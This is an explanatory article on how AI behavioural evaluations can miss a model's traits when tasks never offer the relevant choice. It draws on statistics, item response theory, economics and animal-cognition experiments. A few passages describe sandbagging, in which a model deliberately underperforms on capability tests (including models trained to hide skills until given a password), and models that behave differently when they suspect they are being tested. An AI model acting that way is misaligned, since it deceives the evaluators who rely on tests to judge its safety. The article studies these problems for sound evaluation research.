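# Elicitation gaps in behavioural evaluation: how a test can miss a model's traits by never offering the relevant choice

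## What a behavioural evaluation measures, and how a trait can go unseen

In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators put an artificial intelligence (AI) system into a situation, record what it does, and infer what it can do or tends to do. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests, often to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Evaluators infer a lasting property of the system from a limited number of observed actions, and this inference fails if the property would not affect the system's behaviour at any point in the test.

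Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent (a language model that acts on a computer through tools) is cautious, meaning that it stops to confirm before taking a step that nobody can undo. The company is choosing between two models and does not know that one always confirms before such a step and the other never does. It gives both the same forty office tasks, which involve sorting a spreadsheet, renaming files and drafting replies to customers. All of this work can be undone, because the spreadsheet keeps its earlier versions, anyone can change the file names back, and the drafts are not sent. A program counts the irreversible steps that each model took without confirmation, and both models score zero. Four thousand tasks of the same sort would give the same result, and the company would still not know which model to trust with its customer database.

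A behavioural evaluation has four parts: the model, the situation it faces, the actions open to it, and a scorer. The situation includes the instructions, the files and messages the model can read, and any people or programs that respond to it. An option is an action that the test makes possible through a tool, a permission, a message channel or an allowed answer; some papers call this an "affordance". The scorer turns the record of behaviour into a number, and may be a fixed rule, a program, a person or a second language model working from written criteria. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a "task", each attempt at it a "trial", the scoring logic a "grader", and the complete record of an attempt a "transcript". A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials of each task.

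Evaluators rely on behaviour largely because they have few alternatives. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts behavioural assessments, which treat a system as a black box, with assessments of its internal workings. It argues that researchers do not yet understand those workings well enough to judge a system's safety from them.

### Capabilities and propensities

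Evaluators hope to learn about a system's traits, the stable properties that show in its behaviour under suitable conditions. Traits include capabilities, which are what a system can do when it tries and has what it needs, and propensities, which are what it tends to do when it has several options. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, repeats an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had the capability to write harmful text, as users showed by getting round its safeguards. But it had very little propensity to do so in ordinary use, where it usually declined.

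Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally contrast what a subject can do with what it tends to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* uses a working definition of the distinction because it lacks a precise way to separate skills from propensities. One difficulty is that many scores reflect both. A model whose honesty never changes will still make more true statements as it learns more about the world, so a test that counts true statements can show a rise in honesty when only knowledge has grown.

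*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful account. It treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it is not breaking, and finding out how fragile it is requires applying different amounts of force to glasses of that kind. On this account, a capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task becomes more demanding, and a propensity in how behaviour changes as the incentives do. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks therefore reflects the disposition only in the narrow range of conditions those tasks cover. The caution test did not include the conditions under which caution would show.

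All forty office tasks are what *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks of "no demand" for caution, meaning that this propensity does not affect the outcome at all. The paper's example of a task that does engage a propensity is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5. A system too fond of risk chooses the $500 and a system too afraid of it chooses the $10, so both have lower expected winnings than the $30 option offers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn against confusing a no-demand task with one that only an unbiased system can do well. A good result on the latter is evidence of balance, while a good result on a no-demand task is no evidence about the propensity.

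### Five conditions for a behaviour to reach the score

A behaviour has to meet five conditions before it can show up in a score. The reckless behaviour of the model in the example could fail any of them and so go uncounted.

1. The option exists. If no task contains a step that nobody can undo, the model has nothing to be reckless with.
2. The model notices the option. The agent has a command that permanently deletes records, but only a manual that it never opens mentions the command.
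3. The situation gives a reason for the behaviour. The agent knows the command, but every task is to summarise the records, and deleting them would serve no purpose.
4. The model can carry the behaviour out. The agent tries to delete records without asking, gets the syntax wrong and gives up, and the zero passes for restraint.
5. The scorer records the behaviour. The agent deletes the records with a script it has written, while the scoring program looks only for the delete command.

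A test gives a trait an opportunity to show when the relevant option is open, the model can notice it, and the trait is relevant to the situation. Ordinary test suites may lack opportunities that come up often in daily use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of agents that rely on outdated information, a fault that may show only in real-world use.

If any one condition fails, the result is zero (in a probability model the chances multiply), and the zero looks the same whichever condition failed. A reader can find some failures in the transcript, such as a botched command or a home-made script, because the agent did something. If the option was missing or the agent never noticed it, the transcript shows only ordinary work, just as a cautious agent's would. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) take a general warning from the study of animal behaviour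 that failure to detect a capacity does not establish its absence.

They also describe a case similar to the caution example, in which two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Both receive the same score because it is based on the discount. The negotiators behaved differently, so a better scorer would have caught the difference. In the caution test, however, the two models behaved alike, so no scorer could have used those records to tell them apart.

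The condition about reasons needs the most care in a test of propensity. The evaluator wants to find out whether a given reason is enough to make a model act, so the situation has to supply some reason, but not one so strong that any model would act on it. Voudouris and colleagues list features that could influence the model: whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified, whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, and whether anything hints at monitoring. If a cue suggests the behaviour itself, it is a nudge, and a positive result may reflect the cue more than the model's propensity.

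A capability test measures whether the model meets the condition of being able to carry out the behaviour, so a failure is a real finding as long as the other four conditions hold. In a propensity test, this condition is a source of error, because a model that lacks the skill to misbehave can appear well behaved. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with this by writing easy questions, so that a lack of skill would seldom decide the answer.

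### Two uses of "elicitation gap"

Elicitation is everything an evaluator uses to bring out a behaviour, including prompts, tools, budget, extra training and the design of the situation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out and what the system would show under suitable conditions.

The term "elicitation gap" is used mostly in capability testing, where the usual cause is weak prompting or a minimal set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, works on this problem across its main risk areas. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common remedies. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or build a program that guides the model through repeated attempts. The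 institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited them. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

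A missing opportunity produces a gap that fits the same definition, but for a different reason. With weak prompting, the model faces the problem but has too little help with it. In the caution test, the problem never arises, and better prompts on the same forty tasks would not change that. The two causes overlap when the missing item is a tool. If an agent fails a hacking task because it has no command line, the failure reflects both weak elicitation and a missing option.

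How evaluators try to close the gap matters more. When they test for a capability, they can push the system hard, because completing the task shows that it has the capability, provided that the help it received did not include the answer. Pushing hard can spoil a measurement of propensity. Voudouris and colleagues object to prompts crafted to provoke harmful behaviour because evaluators cannot tell from the results whether a system would behave that way reliably across the situations that matter or only under contrived provocation. The remedy for the caution test is a task with an irreversible step and an ordinary reason to take it, because pressing the agent to be reckless would measure something else.

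### Other causes of a low score

A low score can also come from a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model has the ability and notices the opportunity to use it, but holds back. This differs from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from open refusal, where it hides nothing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with formalising the idea for capability evaluations, and describes later work on recovering withheld abilities, some of it with models that researchers had trained to hide a skill until given a password. These methods can work when a model withholds an ability, but they would not help with the caution test, where neither model withheld anything.

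Models may also act differently because they suspect a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test and not mention it, or mention it and behave as before. How much the suspicion changes behaviour is unsettled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) brings together findings that range from a limited effect of voiced suspicion on benchmark behaviour in several open-weight models to a clear rise in refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5.

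A model that suspects it is being tested may sandbag, or it may simply take more care. A test can fail to offer the relevant choice without either suspicion or sandbagging. Two models that did not suspect a test and had no wish to mislead anyone would still have scored zero on the office tasks. Making those tasks more realistic would not have changed the result unless it added an irreversible step.

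Small samples are the remaining cause, and the easiest to confuse with a missing opportunity. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 trials, but will occur about ten times in a million uses after release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people call a released model more often than its testers did, and on more varied inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) separates these two differences. Evaluation can miss a failure because the test inputs differ in kind from those in real use, or simply because real use often involves thousands of times more inputs of the same kind. Running more trials of the same tasks helps with scale. It does not help when the opportunity is missing, which is an extreme form of the difference in kind, because the behaviour cannot occur in any of those trials.

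Often only a few tasks in a large test suite give the model a chance to show the trait being tested, which makes the suite's size misleading. If five of a thousand office tasks include an irreversible step, the suite tests caution only five times. Dividing the number of reckless acts by the total number of tasks also counts the other 995, which provide no evidence about caution.

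## When a score of zero carries information

A score of zero is evidence that a model lacks a trait only if a model with the trait would probably have scored higher. That probability depends on the test as well as the model, and an evaluator can often estimate it before running the test.

### Dispositions and benchmark averages

Voudouris and colleagues, who treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, take three requirements from the philosophy of dispositions. Something about the system, together with something about its situation, must cause the behaviour. The disposition must come in degrees. And it must make sense to compare two systems even if nobody has tested them under identical conditions. To measure a disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, changes the situation, and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. In their notation the evaluator estimates

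p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the situation that influence it, and θ for the relevant properties of the system. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary at once. For arithmetic, π might contain the number of steps in a problem and the number of digits in each figure, and a fair summary of the curve would be the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds. For a propensity, π contains incentives, such as how urgent a user's need appears. Only experiments can show how far any of these features moves a given model.

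A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, produces a single percentage. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, then a piece of chocolate, then two people's hands, and records whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the tea gets a temperature of 62.5 per cent. The number tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it depends on which objects happened to be nearby, and nobody can extend it to temperatures outside the range in which those objects respond. Voudouris and colleagues view a score of 62.5 per cent on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, in the same way.

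A zero can also be uninformative. If all eight tea indicators had been tubes whose liquid reaches the mark only at 200°C, every cup would have scored zero, whether fresh or an hour old.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines traits behaviourally, without referring to hidden dispositions. A trait is a score computed from a model's inputs and responses, and a model has the trait consistently, or fails to, on a particular distribution of inputs. By this definition, the two office agents are equally cautious on the office tasks, and the test missed nothing. The definition is coherent, but it doesn't help the company, which asked about a customer database outside that distribution.

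Ward and colleagues also discarded cases that tested nothing. To measure logical coherence, they asked models whether a general statement was true (birds have wings), whether a particular case fell under it (a blackbird is a bird), and whether the conclusion followed (blackbirds have wings). They excluded any case in which a model did not accept both premises, because rejecting the conclusion would not have been incoherent.

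### Five factors and a likelihood ratio

The five conditions that a behaviour must meet to reach the score can be written as five probabilities. For one episode, meaning one run of one task,

P(behaviour counted) = P(option open) × P(noticed) × P(attempted) × P(carried out) × P(recorded)

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions held. The trait should make its difference in the third factor, the chance of an attempt, which also depends on the situation (psychologists study this dependence under the name of trait activation theory). Write q₁ for the whole product when the model has the trait and q₀ for the product when it does not.

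Suppose the evaluator runs n independent episodes and counts no instance of the behaviour. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the model has the trait, divided by its probability if the model lacks it:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The evaluator updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds of the trait by Λ. A ratio of 0.1 divides the odds by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

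If any one of the five factors is zero for both kinds of model, then q₁ and q₀ are both zero, and Λ is 1 for every value of n. In the caution test the first factor is zero, so the results of the forty tasks should not change what the company believes about its two agents.

The ratio is also 1 when q₁ and q₀ are equal but not zero, which happens if the situation puts so much pressure on a model that it acts whether or not it has the trait. Kaur compares a case where the two rates are far apart with one where they are nearly equal. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. The success rate against unsafe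 models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone does not determine how strongly a failed campaign counts as evidence of safety.

A factor can also shrink without reaching zero, and then the score improves for the wrong reason. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, sorts outcomes into safe, unsafe, and failing to do anything useful. When the researchers withheld screenshots from agents on a set of 200 cases, the average share of unsafe outcomes fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, mainly because the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent. Among the remaining cases, the unsafe share fell only from roughly 20 to 18 per cent.

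Evaluators therefore need a third verdict besides "found" and "not found". *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with checks on content moderation, proposes "uninformative". One of its examples is a check that could not have been triggered however poor the moderation was. The result of the caution test is also uninformative.

### Two worked examples

An agent completes 1,000 episodes and never takes an irreversible step without confirmation. Only 20 of those episodes offered an irreversible step and an ordinary reason to take it. When the agent has that chance, how often might it act without confirmation?

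The usual answer to this kind of question is an upper bound: the rate p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. With 20 opportunities, (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.139. The agent might act recklessly in up to about 14 per cent of opportunities. If the evaluator uses 1,000 in place of 20, the bound falls to 0.3 per cent. (Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 15 and 0.3 per cent here.)

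Both bounds are correct, but they refer to different rates. The smaller one applies to episodes drawn from the same mixture, in which one in fifty offers the chance to act recklessly. If the agent then works in a department where half the jobs involve an irreversible step, the evidence is consistent with reckless acts in up to 7 per cent of jobs, more than twenty times the smaller bound. If the test offers no opportunities, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, so the test cannot rule out any rate, even 100 per cent.

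Kaur proves the general point with a simple construction in which all the harm lies in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples but real users almost always do. A clean test result then places no limit on harm after release, unless the evaluator has further reason to think the test inputs resemble those from real users.

Even the figure of 20 may be too high, because the calculation treats the opportunities as independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote ten variations of each of two scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the count by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 20 opportunities provide about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones.

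Published results often omit the numbers needed for any of this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0 per cent, without a denominator or a rounding rule, does not establish that the count was exactly zero. Its audit of developers' reports also found denominators that count different things. In one report on Google's Gemini models, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge. The number of challenges therefore cannot be used as the number of independent trials.

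In the second example, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be reckless or cautious. The evaluator assumes that a reckless model acts without confirmation in 40 per cent of opportunities and a cautious one in 2 per cent. The model then has five opportunities and confirms every time. A reckless model would do this with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 and a cautious one with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904. The likelihood ratio is 0.086, so the probability that the model is reckless falls from 50 per cent to 0.086 / 1.086, or about 8 per cent. If the model had no opportunities, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 50 per cent, however many other tasks the model completed.

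This assumes that the model notices every opportunity and can carry out the act, and that the scorer detects every reckless act. If the model notices only half of the opportunities and the scorer detects only half of the reckless acts, the chance of recording a reckless act at each opportunity falls to 10 per cent for a reckless model and 0.5 per cent for a cautious one. After five opportunities with no recorded reckless act, the probability that the model is reckless is still about 38 per cent. The evaluator would need about 25 such opportunities to bring it down to 8 per cent.

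The answer depends just as much on the assumption that reckless models act recklessly in 40 per cent of opportunities. If the rate is only 10 per cent, five opportunities without a reckless act still leave about a 40 per cent probability that the model is reckless, even with perfect noticing and scoring. An evaluator can estimate the rate by running the test on a reference model known to have the trait. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the rate.

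A score of zero can still be informative. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, gives a model many opportunities to show the harms it covers. Kaur calculates that if a model complies with none of them, the odds that its true compliance rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall about fourteenfold. The same result lowers the odds of a rate of one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by less than a quarter.

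### Items that cannot tell two test-takers apart

Educational testing has long had a theory of which questions are worth asking. Item response theory (IRT) gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Someone one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance if a is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if a is 3, so an item with a larger a separates stronger from weaker test-takers more sharply.

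The formula determines how useful an item is for estimating θ. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As θ changes, the log-likelihood of the answer changes at the rate a(y − P). The average square of this rate, a²P(1 − P), is called the Fisher information. It determines how precisely the answers can locate θ, and it adds up over independent items. When a is zero, every value of θ fits the answers equally well, so the information is zero no matter how many such items a test includes.

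In this statistical model, an item with zero discrimination has a P of one half for every test-taker. The office tasks differ slightly because their result never varied. Let θ stand for recklessness and b for the level of recklessness at which an AI model would take an irreversible step half of the time. Where a task offers no such step, no amount of recklessness is enough, so b is infinite, and both P and P(1 − P) are 0. An item provides no information wherever P stays the same as θ changes, whatever the value of P.

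Information is also low where the curve is nearly flat. If a is 1 and a test-taker's ability is five units above an item's difficulty, the item gives 0.0066 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an item of matching difficulty. About 38 of the easy items give as much information as one well-matched item. A large benchmark that current models almost always pass can therefore give as little information about them as a test with very few well-matched items.

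Voudouris and colleagues object to how AI researchers usually apply IRT. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from one table of passes and failures, so a high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and adding or removing a system changes the estimates. Kearns (2025) reports a related problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Factor models extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, and Kearns finds that these abilities are often proxies for model size.

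A zero in the table of scores could mean that the model was cautious or that the task never gave it the opportunity to show the trait. To tell which, somebody has to examine the task and describe what it demands without looking at the scores.

### Traits with an ideal band

In the standard formula more ability never hurts. Propensities often work differently, since too much caution can spoil a task as surely as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a band, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the probability of success is

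P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

with r = (b_u − b_l)/2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Here r is half the width of the band. The divisor makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope a′ keeps it close to one half at the edges even when the band is narrow.

The choice among the $10, $30 and $500 options has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion. Under the formula with a equal to 1, a system at −1 always picks the $30 gamble, while systems at 1, 2 and 3 pick it about 54, 17 and 4 per cent of the time. If the band widens without limit in both directions, the probability of picking the gamble approaches 1 for every system, which is how the formula represents a no-demand task.

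To test the model, the researchers used system prompts (standing instructions given before the questions) to push twelve language models towards seven levels of four propensities, then estimated θ from the answers. In most cases the estimates followed the instructed level closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Among the clear exceptions was Nemotron, which barely responded to instructions to be introverted or extraverted and had a correlation of 0.12.

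They also checked whether the bands help to predict success on questions written for other purposes. One check used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, to test the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. A classifier given only the capabilities each question required ranked a success above a failure 67 to 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adding each question's band for that propensity raised the averages by just under two points. On six existing benchmarks, a classifier trained on five and tested on the sixth gained 1.9 points from the bands, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. When the training data included questions from all six, the bands gave no reliable gain.

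These improvements are modest. The classifier's inputs described the questions, so the results mainly show that the width and position of a band matter to success, which is a narrower conclusion than "a measured propensity predicts behaviour elsewhere". Width matters in its own right because a midpoint alone cannot separate a no-demand question from one that only a neutral system gets right. When the researchers replaced each band with its midpoint, predictions on the 360 questions got worse in all six comparisons, and five of these differences were statistically significant.

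### Shoppers whose budgets never cross

When economists tested whether people choose consistently, they found that some passes were uninformative. In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first. A consistent shopper should not later buy the second bundle when the first costs less.

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs $4 a kilo and beans cost $3, and in the second week the prices swap. Each week she buys 2.25 kilos of the more expensive food and 1 kilo of the cheaper one. In both weeks she could have bought the other week's bundle for $10.75 and had $1.25 left for more food, so her choices don't fit any stable preference in which more food is better than less.

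Such a contradiction is possible because the two budget lines cross. To produce it, she must choose from a particular three sevenths of each line. If she picked points at random, she would contradict herself with probability 9/49 and pass with probability 40/49, or about 82 per cent. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) contains a two-good example with the same pass rate. A consistent shopper always passes, so a pass lowers the odds that she chooses at random by only about 18 per cent.

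Now suppose both prices halve in the second week. The new budget line lies wholly outside the old one, so she could not have afforded the second week's bundle in the first week. Any two choices pass the test, even random ones, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, made this a routine check. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), he took Gary Becker's idea of consumers who choose at random on their budget lines and asked how often the tests would detect them. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, explain that without such a check, when data pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or the conditions were so weak that almost anything would have passed.

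The pass rate for random choices can differ greatly between tests in the same study. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) examines whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, and reports how often random choices pass each of its tests. Random choosers pass one test 42.7 per cent of the time and another 0.05 per cent of the time. A pass on the second is far stronger evidence, though both would appear in a summary as "consistent".

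More data of the same kind may not help much. Crawford and Tian simulated random choices with price variation modelled on American grocery records. With ten observations per shopper, more than 90 per cent passed once there were nine goods to choose from. With fifty observations, 95 per cent still passed at twenty goods. Choosing the budgets carefully can even make the test easier to pass. Some experimenters set each new budget so that the previous choice is exactly affordable. In the simulations with ten goods, 97 per cent of random choosers passed under this rule, against 77 per cent when budgets were drawn without it. An extreme set of prices could shift the next budget so far in or out that the two budgets crossed less.

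### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for trying to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can, and searches for a reward function that would explain the agent's actions. There is always more than one. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record, and doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best.

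A more practical ambiguity comes from which situations were observed. Suppose an office agent's reward is the value of the work it completes, minus a penalty for any delay, minus a penalty c for each irreversible step it takes without asking. The last term is zero in all forty office tasks whatever the agent does, so a value of 1,000 for c fits the records as well as a value of zero, and no analysis of them can narrow the range.

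One suitable task narrows the possible values of c. If asking for confirmation causes a delay that loses 5 points, an agent that maximises this reward will ask when c is above 5 and go ahead when c is below 5. Tasks with longer delays can then bracket the value. An agent that asks when the delay loses 5 points but not when it loses 20 has a penalty between 5 and 20. Voudouris and colleagues recommend this procedure for propensities in general.

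Two goals may lead to the same action even when the task includes an irreversible step. An agent may ask for confirmation because it wants to avoid irreversible harm, or because someone is watching and asking looks responsible. To tell these goals apart, the evaluator needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. Ward and colleagues use this idea to test intention by guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the model changes what it does. In their example, a user reports a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. The model fails the test if it repeats this answer after the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way. If it recommends aspirin instead, then it had intended to get the ambulance called.

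### Can a finite test measure a disposition?

A sceptic may object that this argument would make every test uninformative. A disposition covers what a system would do in an unlimited range of situations, and any test contains a limited number. Infinitely many response curves fit the same finite set of results, so a test with twenty opportunities would seem to leave the disposition as uncertain as a test with none.

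The premise is true, but it applies equally to fragility, and engineers still rate materials without striking a beam in every possible way. They form a hypothesis about which features matter, such as the size of a load, vary those features, and infer what would happen at loads they never apply. Voudouris and colleagues propose the same approach for behaviour that is too dangerous to test directly. They would find harmless tasks that share the relevant structure, measure how behaviour varies across them, and extrapolate. A finite test can also decide between two stated hypotheses without covering every situation. In the example above, the evaluator's estimate fell from 50 per cent to 8 after five opportunities because a reckless model and a cautious one were expected to produce different results.

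The sceptic does establish that the inference depends on an assumption that must come from outside the test: the evaluator has picked the features that matter, and behaviour changes with them in a regular way. Engineers have a well-tested theory for loads on beams. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory identifies which features of a situation bring out deception in language models or determine how hard a problem is for them. They describe finding features common to the harmless and the dangerous tasks as the main scientific difficulty. A model that is cautious with ten files might be reckless with ten million, or might be reckless only when the instruction comes from another program. An evaluator who has varied the number of files and the source of the instruction has some evidence about both possibilities.

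## What tests of people and animals had already shown

Psychologists and animal behaviour researchers met this problem long before anyone tested a language model. They also inferred stable traits from a few observed actions, and several times a trait that seemed to be missing appeared after someone changed the test.

### Strong situations and relevant ones

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality scores predict behaviour poorly. The correlation between people's trait scores and their behaviour in a particular situation seldom rose above about 0.3. This could mean that stable traits hardly exist, or that researchers had often measured behaviour in situations where a trait could make little difference.

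Mischel's later idea of strong situations supports the second conclusion. A strong situation gives everyone the same clear reason to do the same thing. Timid and bold drivers both stop at a red light, so an observer can't tell which are bold. When the light turns amber, drivers have a choice, and some speed up. In a strong situation, the behaviour is about equally probable with and without the trait, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

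To reveal a trait, a situation must give people an occasion to express it as well as the freedom to choose. A man alone in a waiting room can do more or less as he likes, but his behaviour is unlikely to show whether he is generous, because nobody there needs anything from him. Trait activation theory, which Robert Tett set out with Hal Guterman in 2000 and with Dawn Burnett in 2003, addresses this need for an occasion. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, describe its central idea as that traits are potentials, which people express when the context activates goals related to the trait.

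Tett and Guterman tested the idea on students, who completed personality questionnaires and then said what they would do in a series of written scenarios. Judges rated how relevant each scenario was to each trait. The students' trait scores predicted their intentions better in scenarios the judges rated as more relevant. The judges based their ratings on the scenarios' content, not the students' answers, so the result was not circular. However, the study measured what students said they would do, which may differ from what they would have done.

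In assessment centres, assessors watch job candidates in several exercises, such as a group discussion and a role play, and rate the same traits in each. Ratings of one trait often agree poorly between exercises, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors are measuring nothing stable. Filip Lievens and colleagues found in 2006 that the ratings agree better when the exercises call for the trait. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because exercises gave candidates little occasion to show the trait being rated.

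The form a trait takes can also change with the situation. An extravert may be sociable among friends and assertive, even aggressive, in a negotiation. Whole Trait Theory, which Han and colleagues also describe, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states whose average is fairly stable and whose spread depends on goals, cues and other people. One observation is a single draw from that distribution. Han and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the situation in language models given personality instructions, which differed more clearly in small talk than in negotiation. Gordon Allport made a related point in 1937. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) explains it with the example of agreeableness, which appears as reassurance in one situation and as a cooperative compromise in another. An observer who counts only kind words would miss the compromise.

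Zhang and colleagues also summarise the work of the psychologist David Funder, who describes a situation partly by the responses it allows. On that view, a complete description of a personality test must list what the person could have done.

### What gibbons could get hold of, and what they wanted

Gibbons once had a reputation for being slow-witted. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, an article about a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal, describes a test in which an ape had to use a thin stick to bring a banana within reach. Chimpanzees and some monkeys managed it quickly, but gibbons did not. The researcher Benjamin Beck realised that a gibbon's hooked hand is excellent for swinging between branches but very bad for this kind of handling. Gibbons can hardly pick up a string from a flat surface, so in 1967 Beck gave them raised strings, which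 they pulled.

Later work makes the old view hard to defend. In *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, Cunningham, Anderson and Mootnick gave hoolock gibbons a rake-like object and food they could not reach by hand. With no specific training, the gibbons used the object to pull the food in within 90 seconds of first seeing the apparatus. This was an easy form of the problem because the gibbons only had to pull the rake, so the result does not show whether they would place a rake behind food themselves.

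Gibbons can also fail a test because they have little reason to try, a different obstacle from the strings that Beck's gibbons could not grip. In 1962 Gershon Berkson let four gibbons watch while he hid food in one of two places, then made them wait before choosing. After 20 seconds they chose correctly 80 per cent of the time if the food was raisins, which they loved, but less than half the time, no better than guessing, if it was celery, which they did not. An experimenter who used only celery would have concluded that gibbons forget where food is hidden within 20 seconds.

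### The elephant that ignored the sticks

Elephants had also done badly on problems that chimpanzees solve. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They first put fruit beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure and supplied bamboo sticks. No elephant used a stick to reach for the fruit, although all three handled the sticks readily, using them to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors.

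The team then moved outdoors, hung fruit from a cable above trunk height, and supplied something to stand on as well as sticks. The two females, aged 33 and 61, had an aluminium tub. The male, a seven-year-old named Kandula, had a plastic cube that he already knew as a toy. For six sessions he tried and failed to reach the fruit. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and took the food. He used the cube this way nine times in the next session, and later fetched it from behind a wall. When the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he used that in three sessions out of four. He never used a stick to get food.

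Foerder and colleagues explain the difference by the trunk, which an elephant uses to smell and feel its food as well as to hold things. When an elephant grips a stick, the tip of its trunk curls back and may close, so it loses the sense that would guide it to the fruit. Standing on the cube brings the open trunk closer to the fruit. Kandula ignored the sticks and used the cube when both were in the yard, which is good evidence that the earlier tests had offered a poor option. It is weaker evidence for the trunk explanation, because Kandula also knew the cube as a toy and may have been readier to use it for that reason. The experiment had no condition that separated the two explanations.

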